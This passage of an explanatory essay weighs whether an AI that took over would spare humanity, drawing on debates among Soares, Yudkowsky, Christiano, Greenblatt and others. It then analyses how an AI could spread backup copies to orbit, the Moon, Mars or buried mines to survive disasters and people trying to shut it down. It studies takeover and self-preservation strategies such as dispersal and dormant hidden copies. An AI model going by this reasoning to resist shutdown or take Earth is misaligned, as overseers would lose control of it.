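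This argument is hard to reconcile with Tipler's view that AIs would leave Earth and take no further interest in it. If an AI left billions of people behind with working chip plants, they could create its most dangerous competitor.

But the threat comes from what people can build, so the AI could remove it by taking away their advanced chips and large data centres and stopping them from making more. People can farm, raise children and run towns without those things, as they did until recently. They would have lost control, probably for good, which could be an existential catastrophe even though they would not be extinct.

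How much an AI would gain by killing people rather than sparing them depends on how powerful it is. Christiano agreed that killing most people might be the easiest way for a relatively weak AI to win a conflict, but he thought the gain would be negligible for a very powerful one. Carl Shulman, another researcher who replied to Soares, suggested that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent police to each person without using much energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive.

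This motive would therefore be most dangerous early on, when people could still build a rival and the AI could not yet reliably stop them. Later, the AI could choose surveillance, and even a small reason to spare people would make that the better choice.

### An AI with no reason to spare anyone

All these arguments can be combined into one condition. Let *g* be everything the AI would gain by taking the part of Earth that people need, including any safety it gained by getting rid of them. Let *c* be what it would lose or use up in taking that part, and let *r* be the most it would give up, for any reason, to spare the people there. The AI takes that part of Earth if *g* − *c* is greater than *r*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a version of this for an agent that cares somewhat about a region, but not enough to give up the resources there.

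If *r* is zero, any net gain from using Earth is enough, even if the AI would lose very little by leaving it alone. The view that everyone would die depends on an AI of this kind, one with no moral or practical reason to spare people. Soares says his essay is about an AI that is truly indifferent. If *r* is even slightly above zero, the size of space matters, because the more the AI already has, the less Earth may add, and a weaker reason would be enough to save people.

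An AI that valued people in some form might still not save them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would have to value flourishing people in particular, because an AI with slightly different tastes might prefer to replace people or alter them beyond recognition.

The disagreement about *r* leads to very different forecasts. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt accepts that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industrial expansion. But he thinks most such AIs would have at least a small motive. He estimates that if AI takes over, there is about a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction.

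## The view that an AI would keep Earth for people on purpose

An AI with mostly alien goals might still have some reason to leave people a place to live. It might care about them slightly, find them interesting, have promised them Earth, or worry that someone more powerful would punish it for destroying them. Even a weak reason might be enough once the AI had the rest of the solar system.

### Slight concern for people

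Christiano argued that an AI might care slightly about people in long exchanges with Soares in 2023, in the comments on two of Soares's essays, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many things they care little about, including the treatment of fictional characters. If an AI's preferences were anywhere near as varied, he argued, it would be surprising if none of them favoured keeping people alive.

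Christiano used "concern" to mean caring a little about what weaker creatures want. Many people feel this way about cows and will kill one for meat but not for no reason. This attitude arose as a by-product of evolution. Training might also produce it in AIs, since they learn from human writing and developers reward them for being considerate. Such a slight concern would also reduce an AI's performance too little for training to remove it.

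Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long list of accidents in our history, which no AI shares. For example, our ancestors traded favours, lived mostly among allies, and weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to them or owed them something. Christiano thought the list supported his own view, because if ten separate accidents could each make a species kinder, other kinds of mind would probably have had some of their own.

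A more serious objection is that an AI might care about people in the wrong way. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but it might replace people with an improved version, which he wouldn't count as survival. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argued that human niceness depends on so many details that a very different mind's version would probably look nothing like it. He told Christiano that he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into wiser creatures that understood friendship. Another commenter would spend a large part of their own money to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

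Christiano answered that most people trying to help a creature would try something else if they saw that it hated their plan. Humans, unlike chickens, could tell an AI what they wanted. Soares said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

Someone else asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences about people that conflicted with their own. He disputed only the idea that it would be so indifferent to people that it would kill everyone for a small practical gain. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions.

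In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that an AI would have about an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to spare people, either from its own concern or because aliens or other outsiders would reward it. He saw about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, because the AI might be in a hurry, be racing rivals, or never get round to such a minor goal. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. A reader who shared many of his intuitions gave AIs at most a 10 to 15% chance of caring even a little, and about a 1% chance of getting this concern from training. Both sets of numbers are guesses, because nobody has a superintelligence to study.

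The same reader gave an example of an AI that would spare people but give them nothing more. Suppose it loses one point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes, and gains 10 points for each star it gives to people. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up to 8 million stars to avoid that. But it would never give people a star that it could use itself. It would also kill everyone if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy, which might have 100 billion stars. An AI that cares slightly about people therefore might not give up even a tiny fraction of what it expects to own to save them, because that fraction could be a whole galaxy, which it would value more than humanity.

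### Curiosity about people

Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated by life until they fully understand it. In an open letter to future AIs, Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) gives a reason that could last longer. An AI that spares humanity can still change its mind, the letter argues, but one that destroys humanity might later find a use for people and have to recreate them. The letter adds that humans are a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution, so studying them could help an AI that later met another such species. It updates a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller.

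How much keeping people alive is worth to the AI depends on whether it could recreate them later. Let *q* be the chance that it later wants living people, *V* what they would then be worth to it, and *R* the value of the resources it would need to recreate them. Keeping people alive now is worth *q* times the smaller of *V* and *R*. For an AI that couldn't recreate people, that is *q* × *V*. But if it had stored everyone's genomes and detailed records of their brains and societies, *R* might be tiny, and it would gain little by keeping the original people alive. Chakrabarti adds that recreated people would be much less inclined to trust the AI, though this matters only if it needs their trust.

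Curiosity therefore protects people best while the AI can't yet copy what it wants to study. Even then, it might not protect many of them, since a few thousand people in a space station could be enough for research. It also wouldn't guarantee good treatment. Biologists keep laboratory mice alive and healthy, but they use them in experiments that few people would want to undergo.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's curiosity would resemble ours. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of their book's online supplement, they argue that an AI could investigate whatever was useful to it without enjoying murder mysteries as people do. An AI like that would lose interest in humanity once it had nothing useful left to learn.

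### Agreements made while people still have something to offer

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might promise to leave them Earth. Early on, people would have plenty to offer in return, including factories, electricity, legal rights and a commitment not to shut the AI down. An agreement could give most of space to the AI and Earth to humanity, perhaps with a few asteroids for people who wanted to leave.

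Several researchers have proposed deals of this general kind. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests bargaining with early AIs that secretly have their own goals, so that they help stop more dangerous AIs from taking over later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a deal in which countries such as the United States and China agree to share future resources while none of them knows which would come out ahead.

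In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommended training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people and AIs make credible contracts. A risk-averse AI might prefer a guaranteed asteroid to a 50% chance of winning the whole solar system. But if a takeover later became certain to succeed, risk aversion would no longer give the AI a reason to keep the deal.

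Each side would also have to believe the other. *Beyond Control* summarises the work of Salib and Goldstein, who point out that an AI would have good reason to doubt a promise that required people to give up some of their control. They prefer trade that benefits both sides, because then neither wants to end it. This works only while people have something the AI wants to buy.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would have no reason to keep its side of the bargain once it became a superintelligence, because people could no longer punish it. They compare this to European colonists breaking their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In game theory, two players who expect to meet again can cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. Cheating in the last round can't be punished, so a purely self-interested player cheats then.

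#### Would an AI protect its reputation?

One reply is that a powerful AI would still benefit from treating people well because it would deal with them year after year. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), by the economist Henry Thompson, models an AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants zinc that people mine. People keep mining if the AI takes only part of the zinc as a tax, but have little reason to mine more if it takes everything.

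Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year from taking everything, *s* what it gets each year after that, and *T* what it gets each year from the tax. Let *δ* be the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with one this year. If *S* is greater than *T* and *T* is greater than *s*, the AI does better by taxing when

*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes people if *δ* is at least 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He adds that rival AIs could improve people's position, because people could move to whichever AI taxed them least.

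The model's conclusion fails if the AI has a better use for the land. If robots could produce 30 units a year on land where people had been paying 20 in tax, taking over would give the AI more in the first year and every later year, so even a patient AI would have reason to do it. Thompson argues that an AI might leave mining to people because its own time would be better spent on harder problems. But those people would still need land, energy and materials that robots might use more productively.

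Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He suggests people might bribe it to pollute less, but doesn't say what it would accept.

An AI might keep its promise to people to show other AIs that it could be trusted. But those AIs would probably care most about how it treated partners with some power over it. If it broke a promise to people, the other AIs might conclude only that it cheats those who can't fight back. For example, European governments were still willing to make treaties with the colonists after the colonists broke treaties with Native Americans.

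#### Could people build the promise into its goals?

An AI that valued keeping its promises for its own sake wouldn't need a threat or a reward to keep them. But it is hard to know whether an AI has that value and whether the value will last. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a young AI's promise to one made by a four-year-old, who may be sincere but won't feel bound by it as an adult.

They also compare people to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. Buying is worthwhile on average if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But if the dealers know the buyer can't tell the difference, they will bring out the broken cars. Similarly, if developers would release any AI that made a convincing promise, AIs that intended to break their word would make convincing promises too.

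Computer programs can verify that they will cooperate with each other if they can read each other's code. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots will cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might be able to inspect each other well enough to do something similar, but humans can't yet predict from an AI's internal workings what it would do after becoming much smarter.

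This objection is a strong argument against releasing an AI today in exchange for a promise, but a weaker argument that such agreements can never work. Better tools for inspecting AIs could let people tell which promises are reliable. Developers who could do that reliably would also be much closer to building an AI that cared about people, so they might need the agreement less.

#### Would other AIs enforce the deal?

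If several AIs shared power, the others might punish one that broke its promise to people. Two AIs could also supervise the building of a third that they both trusted, and gradually give it the power to enforce their agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a way for superintelligences to deal with each other, but the third AI could also protect Earth if the agreement required it.

The AIs would need a reason to include Earth in that agreement. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that the AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another noted that the colonial powers constantly fought each other while they took other people's land. Rivalry between AIs would help people most if at least one AI cared about the promise and had enough power to bargain for it. The others might then agree because giving up Earth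 would lose them little.

### Fear of being judged by someone more powerful

A superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth could still be wrong about who else was watching. Chakrabarti's letter lists several possibilities for it to consider. Its makers might be running its world as a simulation to test whether it would destroy them. It might later meet aliens who distrust any AI that killed its creators. Another AI, loyal to humanity, might be hiding from it. It might also create AIs in star systems too far away for it to control, and want them to follow a norm against destroying their makers.

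None of this requires the AI to be kind. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is being tested, and it would lose everything by failing, then giving up as much as a millionth of its resources to pass would be worthwhile on average. Christiano suggested that people might build such tests by simulating AIs that wrongly believe they have won and rewarding the ones that behave well. Both letters are meant to bring the idea to future AIs through their training data, though Chakrabarti admits that this is probably "a quixotic move".

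One objection is that the same reasoning favours countless other causes. A hidden judge might care about nematodes or the AI's own earlier versions. It might want Earth turned into a museum, or might reward the AI for expanding as fast as possible. If the AI spent a millionth of its resources on each of a million such causes, it would have nothing left for its own goals, and some of the causes would conflict. The AI could not act on every remote possibility, so it would have to decide which were likely enough to matter.

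An AI that suspects it is in a simulation has more reason to spare humans than to serve most other causes. Anyone thinking of building a superintelligence has an obvious reason to test whether it would kill its makers, and much less reason to test how it would treat nematodes. This makes the simulation argument more specific than a general fear of being secretly judged. But the AI might conclude that its world is real, and then it would have no reason to fear a test.

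The argument about aliens is weaker. As the reader who replied to Greenblatt pointed out, it requires aliens to care about humans in particular. If they just liked happy creatures, an AI could make up for killing everyone by creating a trillion happy beings somewhere else. They might also be satisfied with a small group of survivors, and then the AI would have no reason to preserve the whole planet.

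### What a reserve would need

Keeping Earth habitable would take more than a decision not to kill anyone. If the AI built a Dyson swarm, it would have to manage the sunlight that reached the planet. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so collectors closer to the Sun than Earth could sometimes block sunlight headed for Earth. The AI could turn them edge-on at those times or use mirrors to replace the lost light.

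The AI would also have to limit the heat from any machines it kept on Earth. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight. If machines running on fusion or power beamed from space added 1% to that, the planet would eventually warm by about 2°C. That 1% is about 60 times the power humanity uses now, so the AI could keep a modest amount of industry on Earth but couldn't cover the planet in data centres. Losing 1% of the sunlight would cool Earth by a similar amount.

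An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth for them. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a tiny motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter, or copy their brains into computers. Unlike a reserve, the shelter would leave people with no part of the planet.

People would also have to live with limits on technology if the AI saw a risk that they might build a rival. Banning large data centres might work at first, but better software reduces the computing power needed for a given task. If the amount needed halved every year, after ten years one computer could do what once took about a thousand. The limit would have to become stricter, or someone would have to monitor how people used their computers. Hospitals and weather forecasters would need exemptions, and someone would have to check that these weren't misused.

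Soares thought it unlikely that an AI would leave humanity alive but confined to the solar system and stuck forever with simple technology. Shulman replied that an AI could avoid even those restrictions using few resources. With the AI police he suggested, people might keep advanced medicine and spacecraft but would live under constant surveillance.

Some authority would have to enforce these limits and keep other AIs out. Human governments could do much of the inspection, but they couldn't defend Earth against a superintelligence. In Moravec's scenario, the tame robots guarding Earth eventually become too weak to protect it. A reserve would therefore need a protector that stayed at least as powerful as any AI that tried to take the planet, and people would have no way to remove that protector if it stopped protecting them.

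### Who would run it?

Two reserves with the same land, climate and ban on advanced chips could differ in how much the AI controls people's lives, even if both populations were healthy and well fed. In one, people would elect their own governments, run their own courts, decide how many children to have and change their customs as they like. The AI would look for illegal chip factories and guard the border, but otherwise leave them alone. In the other, the AI would decide how many people there should be, what they learn at school and which of their wishes to grant.

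Good living conditions wouldn't show that people governed themselves. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people might give them healthcare, food and education if this made them more productive. An AI that cared about people could also manage them badly. On another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and another that lets people change but steers them towards its own strange preferences. They add that an AI might like humanity but still want to remove the parts it found unpleasant, like a conservationist who wants to protect nature but would happily edit out the parasites.

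Self-government has dangers too. If the AI never interfered, one person or group might seize the reserve and rule it permanently. A constitution could let people ask the AI to remove a tyrant, but the AI would then have to decide which requests were genuine and who should govern next. Enforcing the limits on technology could also gradually draw the AI into governing, because an AI that watches every laboratory can easily start to influence what people study.

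The AI's reason for sparing people would affect the kind of reserve they got. An agreement could explicitly guarantee self-government, if the AI honored the agreement. An AI that feared a judge would do whatever it thought the judge preferred. A curious AI might let people make their own choices so that it could observe them, or it might run experiments on them.

An AI that cared slightly about people might or might not leave them alone. In the discussion with Soares, one commenter suggested that anyone unsure how to help an alien species could leave it alone. An AI that cared about what people wanted might do that. But an AI that cared only about their happiness might give everyone a drug that kept them content, even if they had voted against it.

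## Which disasters a move off Earth would protect an AI from

Omohundro's first reason for an AI to spread into space was safety, because most damage is local. The protection would depend on the disaster. A nuclear war on Earth would not damage a computer on Mars, but the AI would take any fault in its own software with it.

### What each disaster would do at each site

The table covers only direct damage. "None" under the Moon or Mars means that the machines there would keep running after the disaster, though they might eventually fail without supplies from Earth.

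| Disaster | How often | Earth | Low orbit | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of a 10 km asteroid | About once in 100 million years | Destroys a region; dust and smoke darken the sky for months or years | Rock thrown above the atmosphere could hit satellites | Little or none | None |
| Supervolcano | Estimates run from once in 17,000 years to once in several hundred thousand | Buries a region in ash and dims sunlight for years | None | None | None |
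| Nuclear war | No reliable figure | Destroys cities, power grids and chip plants | Anti-satellite weapons and radiation | None, unless someone targets it | None, unless someone targets it |
| Electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space | No reliable figure | Damages grids and some electronics across a continent | Lingering radiation wears out satellites | None | None |
| Magnetic storm like that of 1859 | 2 to 12% a decade | Blackouts, possibly long ones | Extra drag, poor tracking, radiation | Radiation, but no long power lines to damage | The same, if Mars is in the storm's path |
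| Particle storm like that of 774 AD | About 0.8% a decade | Computer errors and some burnt-out parts | Severe radiation damage | Severe, unless buried | Severe on the surface, if Mars is in the storm's path |
| Pandemic that kills the technicians | No reliable figure | Power and cooling fail within days or weeks | Satellites keep their power but lose ground control | None | None |

The Moon and Mars would escape nearly all direct damage from five of these seven disasters. Low orbit would be much less safe. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb 400 km above the Pacific. The bomb's electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and its radiation disabled several satellites over the following months.

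Many computers on Earth would survive most of these events, but the greater danger would be losing the things they depend on. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, points out that a supervolcano's ash cloud would stop solar and wind power. A data centre on another continent might be undamaged but have no electricity, though one with a nuclear reactor or a geothermal plant could keep running.

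Moving off Earth would do little to protect an AI from a pandemic. An orbital data centre that relied on ground staff would lose them just as one on Earth would. Robots could replace the staff, but robots that could maintain a lunar base could probably also maintain a data centre in Nevada, so they would protect the AI in either place.

### Solar storms reach everywhere

A large eruption on the Sun can throw out a magnetised cloud that disturbs Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance mainly threatens Earth's power grids, because it drives currents through long power lines, which can damage transformers. The eruption can also send out high-energy particles that mainly threaten machines in space, where they flip bits in memory chips and sometimes burn out components.

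The usual benchmark for a magnetic storm is the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs. *Solar extreme events* (2015) cites two estimates of the chance of another within ten years, 12% and 3%. *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) cites 4 to 6%, and another estimate of once in 500 years. Records are too short to settle how often such storms occur. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver, Schrijver and colleagues, 2022), a review of the evidence, notes that three storms since 1859 seem to have been stronger than the storm listed in its table as a once-in-1,000-years event. It also quotes an estimate by the US National Research Council that a severe storm could cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in its first year and take four to ten years to recover from.

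Particle storms can be far larger than any measured directly. Tree rings from 774 AD contain a jump in radioactive carbon, which Cliver and colleagues attribute to a particle storm about 70 times as intense as the largest one measured, in February 1956. *Full Dynamical Model (SOCOL:14C-Ex) of 14C Atmospheric Production and Transport* (2026) counts five confirmed events of this kind and four candidates. *Terrestrial effects of possible astrophysical sources of an AD 774-775 increase* (2013) uses the 774 event alone to estimate a 0.8% chance of another in any decade, which would make another more likely than not over 1,000 years.

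Such a storm could damage electronics even on the ground. *The Variation of Radiation Effective Dose Rates and Single Event Effect Rates* (2022) cites an estimate that a storm ten times as intense as the one in 1956 could destroy 21% of silicon power transistors of a common type if they were not rated for radiation. The 774 storm was several times more intense than that. The risk is lower near the equator, where Earth's magnetic field deflects more particles. *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* (2026) examined 68 years of particle storms, including the effects of muons, one of the kinds of particle involved. Under its standard assumptions, only the 1956 storm noticeably raised the risk from muons in low-latitude cities such as Shenzhen.

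Earth's surface is better protected from radiation than the Moon, Mars or low orbit, with about ten tonnes of air above every square metre. A lunar base would need roughly six metres of soil on its roof to match that. The air on Mars provides only about a fiftieth as much shielding as Earth's does. Satellites in low orbit have almost no air above them, and Earth's magnetic field protects them least near the poles. The orbits with nearly constant sunlight, which Google plans to use for data centres, pass close to the poles.

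The Moon is also a poor backup against solar eruptions because it is so close to Earth. Seen from the Sun, the two are never more than about 0.15 degrees apart, so an eruption heading toward one will almost always reach the other. Mars can be on the opposite side of the Sun from Earth. In July 2012, a huge eruption left the side of the Sun facing away from Earth. According to Cliver and colleagues, it might have caused a bigger magnetic storm than the Carrington event if it had hit Earth.

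A few rarer events could affect every site at once. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024) reports flares of more than 10<sup>34</sup> ergs, about twenty times the energy of the Carrington flare. Researchers have not settled whether the Sun can produce one. Cliver and colleagues estimate that the biggest sunspot group on modern record could have produced a flare of at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>33</sup> ergs, and they note that the stars known to produce superflares differ from the Sun in important ways. Gamma-ray bursts could also reach the whole solar system. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) mentions that such bursts might sterilise large parts of the galaxy, on timescales of around 100 million years.

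### Low orbit depends on constant steering

Satellites in low orbit also threaten each other. They pass each other at about 10 km a second, and operators steer them to avoid collisions. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated how long it would take, on average, for two objects to come close enough to collide if all steering stopped. The average was 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. An average of 2.5 days means about a 33% chance of such an encounter in the first 24 hours.

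The figure depends on how close an approach must be to count as dangerous. A stricter definition raises the June 2025 result from 5.5 days to 23, but the trend is the same. Solar storms make steering harder when it is most needed. During three days of a storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred to counter extra drag from the atmosphere. In such conditions, errors in their predicted positions can reach several kilometres.

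Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision in orbit to a large oil spill, after which operations would continue at higher risk. So a solar storm would probably not destroy an orbital data centre made up of thousands of satellites within a week. But a disaster that removed the ground staff could start a slow build-up of debris, unless the satellites could track and avoid each other on their own. Low orbit is therefore a poor place for an AI to keep its only backup.

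### How much extra sites help

The simplest case for dispersal assumes that the sites fail independently. If each site has a probability *p* of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all *n* sites in that year is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With three sites and a *p* of 1%, the chance is one in a million.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved that an AI or any other entity that could copy itself would have some chance of surviving forever, as long as it kept adding copies. It could add them very slowly. If each site had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, growing to three sites after 1,000 years and six after a million would be fast enough.

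In practice, Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-cause failures to dominate. A common-cause failure is one event that destroys several supposedly separate sites at once. If *c* is its yearly probability, the chance of losing everything in a year is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose *n* is 3, *p* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%. The yearly chance of losing everything is then about 0.1%, nearly all of it from *c*. Over 1,000 years, the chance rises to about 63%, even if the AI replaces each lost site within a year. If *c* is only 0.001%, the chance over 1,000 years falls to about 1.1%. These inputs are illustrative because nobody knows the real values.

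| Number of sites | Chance of losing all within 1,000 years if *c* = 0.1% | If *c* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 3 | 63% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 63% | 1.0% |

A second site helps a lot, but a fourth adds almost nothing in either column. After the first few sites, the AI could become safer only by lowering *c*, which means choosing sites that the same event is unlikely to destroy. For example, three data centres on different continents may be safer than thirty on one power grid.

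A base on Mars would lower *c* only by the share that comes from disasters confined to Earth and its surroundings. If those disasters made up half of the 0.1%, putting one of the three sites on Mars would cut *c* to 0.05% and the risk over 1,000 years from 63% to 39%. If nearly all of *c* came from the AI's own software, going to Mars would make hardly any difference.

All these figures assume the AI can replace lost sites. If it could never replace one, the chance that at least one of three sites would survive 1,000 years would be about 1 in 7,700, even with no common-cause failures. A lunar outpost would do little to lower *c* in the long run, because it would eventually fail without supplies from Earth. Metzger makes the same point about human colonies on Mars.

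### Faults, quarrels and attacks

Software faults are the clearest example of a danger that distance doesn't reduce. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. A radio signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon and at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an AI that updated all its copies together could send the same fault to every copy within half an hour.

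The AI could make its Mars site wait a year before installing anything, or run different software there. An error in the system that detects and replaces lost copies could also endanger every copy, so Sandberg and Armstrong recommend having several such systems that work independently.

But copies that run different software, or learn from different experiences, may come to disagree. They might then fight over resources, or over which of them has the authority to change the others. The number of pairs that could fight also grows faster than the number of sites, since three sites make three pairs and ten make forty-five. Beyond some point, adding another copy could make the AI less safe. Keeping the copies identical reduces the risk of conflict but makes a shared fault more dangerous.

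Deliberate attacks also break the assumption that sites fail independently, because an attacker can choose to hit several at once. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres meant to keep a local failure from spreading. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later, AWS said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, or data in its Bahrain region (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand.

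The separation between the zones protected against a fire or a power cut, but not against a war. Customers who also kept copies in another part of the world could still use those. An AI would face the same problem on a larger scale if people or a rival AI were trying to destroy it. Moving one site to the Moon would put it beyond the range of drones, but an enemy with rockets might attack the lunar site and the ones on Earth at the same time.

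### Would buried sites on Earth be enough?

An AI could get much of the benefit of dispersal without leaving Earth. It could put computers in disused mines on several continents, each with its own power supply, spare parts and no connection to the public grid. Rock and metal shielding would protect them from fallout, electromagnetic pulses and most particles from the Sun. Local power would keep them running if a magnetic storm shut down the grid. Robots could maintain them during a pandemic.

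Moving data centres underground would be quicker than moving them off Earth, since commercial data centres already operate in old mines. Warner (2026) describes this option in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*. Data centres can also be spread out. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE reconsidered its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus. One war could still destroy every site in a small country, but sites could also be spread across continents.

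Space would cost much more at first. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the present cost of reaching orbit at about $1,500 per kilogram, and estimates that orbital data centres would cost the same as ones on the ground if that fell to around $100. The Moon is harder to reach, and Metzger estimates that landing one tonne near a lunar pole requires launching about four tonnes to low orbit. At today's price, launching enough to land 1,000 tonnes would cost about $6 billion, not including the machinery itself.

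Metzger accepts that robotic industry would be easier and cheaper to start on Earth, and that much of it could eventually go underground. He prefers space because he thinks expanding industry on Earth's surface even tenfold would badly damage ecosystems. That is a reason to put a huge economy in space, but a few backup sites would need far less room.

Natural disasters add little to the case for leaving soon. A 10 km asteroid probably would not destroy every buried site on Earth, and the chance of one hitting within 1,000 years is only about 0.001%. Supervolcanoes erupt much more often, but one eruption would not destroy well-supplied mines on other continents. An AI with plans lasting hundreds of millions of years would have more reason to worry about asteroids, but it would also have plenty of time to build a base off Earth.

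Buried sites protect an AI less well against people. Soldiers can drive to a mine and cut off its cooling or dig it up, and a long war could give them time to find every site. A self-sufficient base on Mars would be much harder to reach. It would also survive a slow collapse of Earth's chip industry, which would disable the mines once their spare parts ran out. The safety argument for leaving Earth therefore depends mostly on how much danger the AI expects from human conflict or from people who want to shut it down, and on whether it could do without Earth's factories.

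### Why a cautious AI would keep Earth

An AI that moved away for safety would still have a good reason to keep a site on Earth. If it had self-sufficient bases on Earth, the Moon and Mars, and *c* was 0.001%, its chance of losing everything within 1,000 years would be 1.1%, according to the table. If it abandoned Earth and kept the other two, the chance would rise to about 10%.

Earth would also be an unusually good fallback. After most disasters it would still have thick air for shielding, water for cooling, and warehouses, mines and scrap metal that robots could use. Robots could also repair ruined chip plants, which the Moon doesn't have. An AI with sites on Earth and in space could use either to rebuild the other.

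The AI would do better by giving up Earth completely only if keeping a presence there were itself dangerous. For example, people might use an AI site on Earth to steal its software or send a harmful update to its copies elsewhere. The AI might then cut the link to that site, or keep only a dormant, hard-to-find copy on Earth.

An AI that relied on Earth as a fallback would want to prevent some of the disasters people fear, such as asteroid impacts and nuclear wars. But once robots could maintain the fallback, a pandemic that killed only people would leave it intact.

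## Whether machines could sustain themselves off Earth

An AI's base could outlast Earth's factories only if its machines could build their own replacements, and no machine in space can do that yet. Companies have started putting AI chips in orbit and plan to launch many more. Orbital data centres will probably be the first places off Earth where an advanced AI could run, so it matters how long they would keep working if rockets stopped bringing replacements.

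### Computing in orbit in late 2026

In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use by the thousand on the ground. Forethought reports that a Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has launched 12 satellites and run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit. These installations are tiny. According to *AsterMind V1* (2026), an H100 uses at most 700 watts, while a large data centre on Earth uses hundreds of megawatts.

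Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, reported that launches would be hard to book once SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket retires in 2028. Starcloud also plans to send a prototype to lunar orbit that year (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*). Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites carrying Google's own AI chips in tight formation. In November 2026 Google booked a launch for them on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

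SpaceX has by far the largest plan for data centres in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission allowed it to launch up to one million data-centre satellites for a project called Starmind. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Six days later, Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

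Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that the permit requires SpaceX to start by November 2033, launch 10% of the satellites by 2035 and launch half by November 2038. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives November 2040 as the last deadline. SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit today.

If the new satellites lasted five years, as Forethought assumes for orbital data centres, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day, to keep a million working. The constellation would therefore depend on a constant supply of satellites from Earth's factories.

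### What computing in orbit would cost

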